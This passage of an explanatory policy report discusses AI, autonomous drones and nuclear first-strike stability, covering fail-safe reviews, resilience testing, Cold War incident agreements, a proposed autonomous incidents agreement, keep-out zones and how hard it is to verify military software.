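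The rest of the force also affects whether a measure threatens a rival. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wohlstetter noted that a force able to blunt a poorly executed attack might suggest an intention to strike first unless its owner also had a very strong second strike. Interceptors that could stop 50 drones look defensive alongside a well-hidden retaliatory force, but they raise the same fear of a first strike as a nationwide missile shield when the force also has 2,000 exposed strike drones.

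The timing of a protective measure can matter as much as the measure itself. If a country keeps a third of its launchers moving all year, its rival sees little new activity to interpret when a crisis begins. Keeping them all in garrison and then moving them in a single night provides the same protection but may cause panic. Constant movement uses fuel, spare parts and crew time, so governments are tempted to wait.

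Weapons that can deliver either conventional or nuclear warheads make protective moves harder to interpret. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander missile launchers. If Russia dispersed them to protect them from a drone raid, NATO could not tell from the movement alone whether Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Keeping nuclear and conventional launchers in separate units would reduce the confusion but would also show an enemy which ones to target.

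Predelegation could let a local commander, or even software, scatter the drones, switch to backup radios and disconnect a suspicious network without also giving permission to fire. A false alarm would then do little harm, as with RAND's automatic evacuation order for bombers. Retaliation would still depend on the survival of someone authorized to order it, which is a reason to spend money on backup command posts first.

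### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems

A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to their use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that campaigns for such reviews, describes typical safeguards in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, such as coded locks on weapons, physical switches that prevent detonation and a rule that no one can launch a weapon alone.

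APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that Congress ordered an independent American review in a defence law of December 2021. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. NTI noted that the review was the first of its kind in more than 30 years. It recommended that the reviewers be independent, have appropriate security clearances, and get substantial help from scientists and private companies. It also recommended that they propose changes to equipment, procedures, spending and policy.

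Isabelle Williams, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), names three assumptions behind earlier fail-safe reviews that AI weakens: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review of the launch system alone would also miss AI used in intelligence analysis and targeting, which can affect how a leader understands an attack.

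A review could find the source of each piece of evidence that a leader would see. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from the same model or the same satellite image, in which case the second adds no confirmation. The reviewers could also check who can change the software, how operators would notice a bad update and whether they could work without the software.

The American review is already becoming outdated because it was finished in 2024, before most of the growth in cyber capability that AISI measured. The NCSC's warning about old risk assessments was for organisations in general, but the same reasoning applies to nuclear systems, where a mistake would do far more harm. American and Chinese experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* warned that if AI interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders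 might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked.

Locks and switches cannot settle that judgement. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schelling argued that war results from decisions, which accidents can trigger, so governments must constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer does not stop a president who has the code and believes a false report. A useful safeguard against that danger might be to require leaders to obtain a second, independently produced assessment, and to have forces that can survive while they wait for it.

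A government can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, wants France and Britain to set an example but admits that Russia and China might not respond with similar openness. Even then, a review would have some benefit. If two rivals each have a 1 per cent chance a year of starting a war by accident, and one of them halves its own chance, the combined risk falls from about 2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, most of which comes from the country that did nothing.

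### How could a force prove that it is resilient?

Wohlstetter's comparison of early claims about missiles and aircraft with later results is a warning against trusting specifications. The errors were large and nearly always too hopeful, and people were most hopeful about the systems they knew least about. A force should therefore have to demonstrate what it would have left after an attack. The following tests, with pass marks set beforehand, would cover the main weaknesses:

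1. **Hiding.** A separate team tries to find the launchers with the sensors a rival is likely to have. The result is the share it locates accurately enough to attack.
2. **Loss of command.** Umpires switch off the main headquarters, data centre and satellite links without notice. They measure how many units receive a genuine order and how long it takes.
3. **Work without AI.** Staff carry out the minimum retaliation plan by hand.
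4. **A common flaw.** The testing team chooses one software version, supplier or component, and every unit that uses it stops. Umpires count the remaining units.
5. **Lost links and false orders.** Testers cut off unarmed drones in flight and send forged orders to fire and to halt. The drones should ignore the forgeries and follow their lost-link rules.
6. **Intrusion.** A team using current AI tools attacks a copy of the network while the usual defenders try to stop it. This would supply evidence that tests without defenders cannot.
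7. **Recovery.** Crews rebuild from protected backups and spare parts. Umpires record the time until half the force is working again.

Umpires should also run several tests together, because an attacker would cause several failures at once. A unit may pass the command test by using a data centre that would be unavailable in the common-flaw test. The independent team should choose the failures, since the force's own commanders will be tempted to choose ones they have prepared for.

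A few successful trials are weak evidence about rare failures. After 30 lost-link trials without an error, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300, it could be about 1 per cent. A major software update may make the earlier trials a poor guide to the new version, so a force that updates every month would have to automate much of its testing.

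Test results can deter an attack only if rivals believe them. A government could publish the number of units that passed without revealing where they were or how they communicated, and let outside observers watch the command and recovery tests. Rivals may still suspect that it published only its successes. Announcing the test date and pass marks in advance would make failures harder to hide, but the government would then have to admit publicly when the force had failed.

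## Which agreements could reduce the pressure to strike first?

A government needs an agreement to limit a rival's weapons, or to find out quickly why a rival's drone has just opened fire. It can hide its own launchers and test its backup radios without one.

Some Cold War agreements limited particular weapons, which made a surprise attack less rewarding and so raised a/b, the threshold at which striking first looks better than waiting. These included the 1972 limit on missile defences and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The INF Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the American Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes. Other agreements let each side observe the other, so that neither had to assume the worst.

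A third group of agreements set rules for incidents. They lowered p, each side's estimate of the chance that the other would attack, without restricting the weapons themselves. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. From 1988, they gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

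Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the crews monitoring the radar. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks before, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was harmless.

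### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and sometimes pointed their guns. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Its main rules were simple:

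- Ships that shadow the other side keep a safe distance and stay out of its formations.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Pilots do not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships manoeuvring close together signal what they intend to do.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
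- The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or provide for inspectors. A captain could see from his own bridge whether the other ship was obeying the rules. Complaints went to naval officers who understood ship handling. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

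John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations may explain some of the early improvement, but relations were poor by the early 1980s. But the agreement did not settle political disputes. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

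The agreement fits uncrewed forces badly because its definition of a warship requires a crew and it covers only manned aircraft. Some of its rules would also be harder for a machine to follow. A human captain knows that a gun pointed at his ship is a threat, but software may treat a sharp turn as a threat, and the other side can't know which turns are dangerous.

### What binds anyone in December 2026?

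| Agreement or talks | What it commits anyone to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Nothing since February 2026 | Expired |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Testing, training, senior oversight and a way to switch off systems that misbehave | Political pledge, without China or Russia |
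| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | More talks and a channel for AI incidents | Political commitment |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Spoken, with no published text |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Two more years of work on an instrument | No treaty, and its legal status is open |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty had lost much of its value before it expired.

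In their 2024 statement, the U.S. and Chinese leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This leaves room for AI in early warning and in the advice a leader receives. Some accounts describe the statement more broadly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), for example, describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

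In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The governments were still setting up the channel in mid-November.

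Most of the examples experts give for the channel are civilian. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be before they share it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to do this work, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

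The newest commitment is also the vaguest. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, but the quotation does not mention military decisions.

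Bessent described the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would require a person to take part each time a ship's automatic gun fired. He later said that no major military operation should be launched without a human, which would allow a general to launch a campaign and leave every later attack to software. The second version would restrict very little, and it fits more easily with the new Autonomous Warfare Command that Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports the Pentagon is planning.

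The United States launched the Political Declaration, which more than 50 countries had endorsed by late 2024. The first version included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that countries endorsed left it out. The declaration's rules could make accidents less likely, but they include no inspections or penalties.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on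 autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little for first-strike stability, because the campaign for one is mainly about protecting people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and restrict the rest. A predictable drone swarm built to sink warships might comply with both bans and still give its owner a reason to attack first.

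### The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would regulate how autonomous vehicles behave near another country's forces without limiting how many a country may own. They left many details open, but the 1972 agreement and the weaknesses of the new AI channel suggest what it would need.

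Before any incident, each navy would have to announce the areas where its uncrewed vehicles were exercising, mark them, and say what behaviour the vehicles might treat as an attack. A general warning to stay 500 metres away would help, but a full description of the targeting software would help an enemy too much.

Each navy would then report certain events:

- a collision, or a shot fired without an order
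- a vehicle that has strayed or stopped responding
- signs that an intruder has taken control of a vehicle
- a software fault that could make other vehicles misbehave

The duty officer responsible for the vehicle would call a counterpart in the other navy within minutes. The officer would identify the vehicle, say whether anyone had ordered its action, and describe what nearby vehicles were now doing. National leaders would be told at the same time if the incident involved nuclear forces, but the navies could handle a damaged patrol boat themselves. This should be easier to arrange than the reporting system Triolo describes, because a navy already monitors its own vehicles and does not have to wait for a company to report an incident.

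A telephone call would come too late to stop the first exchange of fire between machines, so the agreement would also need a rule in the software. Both navies could, for example, adopt the same partial circuit breaker, which for ten minutes would let a boat shoot without a person's approval only if it was under fire. The rule would keep the fight small, and the call would help the officers decide what to do when the ten minutes ended.

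A call to report an accidental shot is more useful when attackers are less likely to make the same call falsely. Suppose a commander thinks that one unexplained shot in four is the start of a deliberate attack and the rest are accidents. The other navy promptly reports 90 per cent of its accidents, but when it is attacking, it sends a false report 30 per cent of the time to gain a few minutes. A report then lowers the commander's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 25 to 10 per cent, while silence raises it to 70 per cent. If attackers sent false reports as often as honest navies reported accidents, the commander would learn nothing from a report.

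The other navy should therefore back up its report with something the commander can see, such as turning its boats around. It must also call reliably, because silence from a broken telephone line would look like an attack. A government may also refuse a call for political reasons. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings and routine calls about minor incidents would make a refusal less likely, though they couldn't rule it out.

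### Keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear forces

Rivals could also agree to keep autonomous vehicles away from each other's bomber bases, missile fields, submarine ports, warning radars and command sites. A 30 km zone would give defenders ten minutes between a drone crossing the boundary at 180 km/h and reaching the runway. They could protest or shoot down any drone inside the zone without first having to guess whether it was lost, spying or attacking.

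A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. It bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations, and the two have exchanged lists of these every January since 1992. It covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants but not missile bases or headquarters. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear-related sites and prompt nuclear retaliation. He says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a country with less confidence in its remaining forces might have.

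Keep-out zones work best around places the rival already knows. A zone around a secret command post or a mobile launcher would reveal its location. A government could hide these locations by drawing large zones and leaving some empty, but rivals would object to giving up so much sea or airspace. Underwater zones are also hard to monitor, because a navy may not detect a small, quiet vehicle entering one. The US Navy, which has followed missile submarines since the Cold War, may also refuse to stop.

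A zone would mainly reduce dangerous encounters between countries still at peace. It could not stop an attack like Spiderweb, in which agents hid drones near the bases. But if guards found drones hidden inside a zone, their owner could not pass them off as a routine patrol.

Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in command systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for instance, prevent targeting software from selecting a missile-warning satellite unless a senior officer approved. A firebreak would help even if only one country installed it, but the other country could not see that it was there.

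### Can anyone verify what the software does?

Treaty inspectors can count missiles and silos, and they can use instruments to tell similar-looking weapons apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how INF inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No similar measurement exists for an AI system. Researchers are trying to explain how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

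Autonomy is especially hard to inspect because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval. An inspector could examine its software and find that a person must approve every attack, but the crew could install a different version the next day without any change visible to satellites.

*Observable conduct* avoids this problem. A navy can record whether the other side's boats keep their distance, obey the holding rule and turn away after an accident without knowing how the software works or whether a person was steering. But good conduct in peacetime reveals little about a hidden wartime setting, so this method suits incident rules much better than a ban on autonomous attacks.

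A government can use *declarations* to tell a rival things the rival could not observe, such as whether a vehicle returns home when it loses its link. But the rival then also learns whether jamming would work. The government may also lie, by hiding an autonomous weapon or claiming that a weak force would retaliate automatically. Declarations are most useful when later conduct can expose a lie. If a navy says its boats will never approach within 500 metres, one closer approach will show that the claim was false or the software faulty.

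*Technical checks* could provide evidence after an attack. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. Software would turn the record into a short code, called a hash, that would come out differently if anyone altered the record. The military would deposit the code with an outside body and keep the record secret. If a rival later challenged the attack, inspectors could examine the record and check it against the code. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the code was made, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the operator had time to think.

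Another approach builds the check into the computer chip. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second processor that would let others verify claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. Rivals might not trust each other's designs, so each could supply one processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If either side used a secret weakness in its own processor, the other's processor would reveal it. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

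They also propose that inspectors examine a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If someone had tampered with only 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Other checks would raise these chances, but a secret military project might need only a small number of altered chips. The scheme also concentrates on the most powerful chips, so it might help verify AI running in a large military data centre but would probably not cover a drone's much smaller processor.

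A country could use its existing radars and cameras to check whether others follow incident rules, but it could not reliably check whether they keep a promise never to let software choose a target.

### Would rivals accept limits, and keep to them?

The first reason for doubt is military advantage. Governments that expect autonomous weapons to win battles will not want to give them up, and each can point to rivals that are building them. Bessent said the United States must stay ahead of China in AI even as he announced the understanding on human involvement.

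Mistrust between the United States and China also makes agreements harder to reach. When officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated the risk of runaway AI as almost theoretical and raised American export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

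Promises may also not last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. A country may keep a promise while its rivals are about as strong, then break it once it has an overwhelming lead. Its intentions may also change because new leaders take over or the old ones come to want more. The American approach to AI talks has already changed twice. The incoming Trump team showed little interest in continuing the dialogue until 2026, although Sullivan had urged it to do so.

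These objections are more serious for weapons limits than for incident rules. Suppose each government would lose 1,000 units in an accidental war, and incident rules cut the chance of one from 2 to 1 per cent a year. Each government gains 10 units a year from the lower risk. If it gives up 3 in military advantage by following the rules, it is still 7 better off. A government that secretly ignored the rules would regain the 3, but would lose 5 if its behaviour raised the risk to 1.5 per cent, so it has a selfish reason to comply. Under a ban on autonomous swarms, secretly keeping a swarm might be worth 50, and the prospect of losing 5 would not prevent cheating.

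The main reply to the sceptics is that rivals can compete in AI and still both gain from avoiding a war that neither wants. Writing from China, Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. But a government that thinks accidental war is almost impossible will see little gain in the rules, and one that expects to win by reacting faster will think it has more to lose by accepting them.

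Weapons limits are even harder to set when there are more than two rivals. If the United States, China and Russia each had 1,000 long-range drones, any two fighting together would have 2,000 against the third's 1,000. No set of limits can make every country as strong as the other two combined. Rules for preventing military incidents can include more countries because they do not require equal forces. Moscow signed agreements like its 1972 one with the United States with more than ten other countries. In 2014, the navies of 21 Pacific countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea.

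An attacker could still exploit the rules by calling its opening shots an accident and using the ten-minute hold to destroy more boats. If the victim has 200 boats in scattered groups and loses ten during the hold, it can still fight and has lost little by checking. If all 200 are in one harbour, it may lose the whole fleet in those ten minutes, so its commanders will have good reason to refuse any holding rule.
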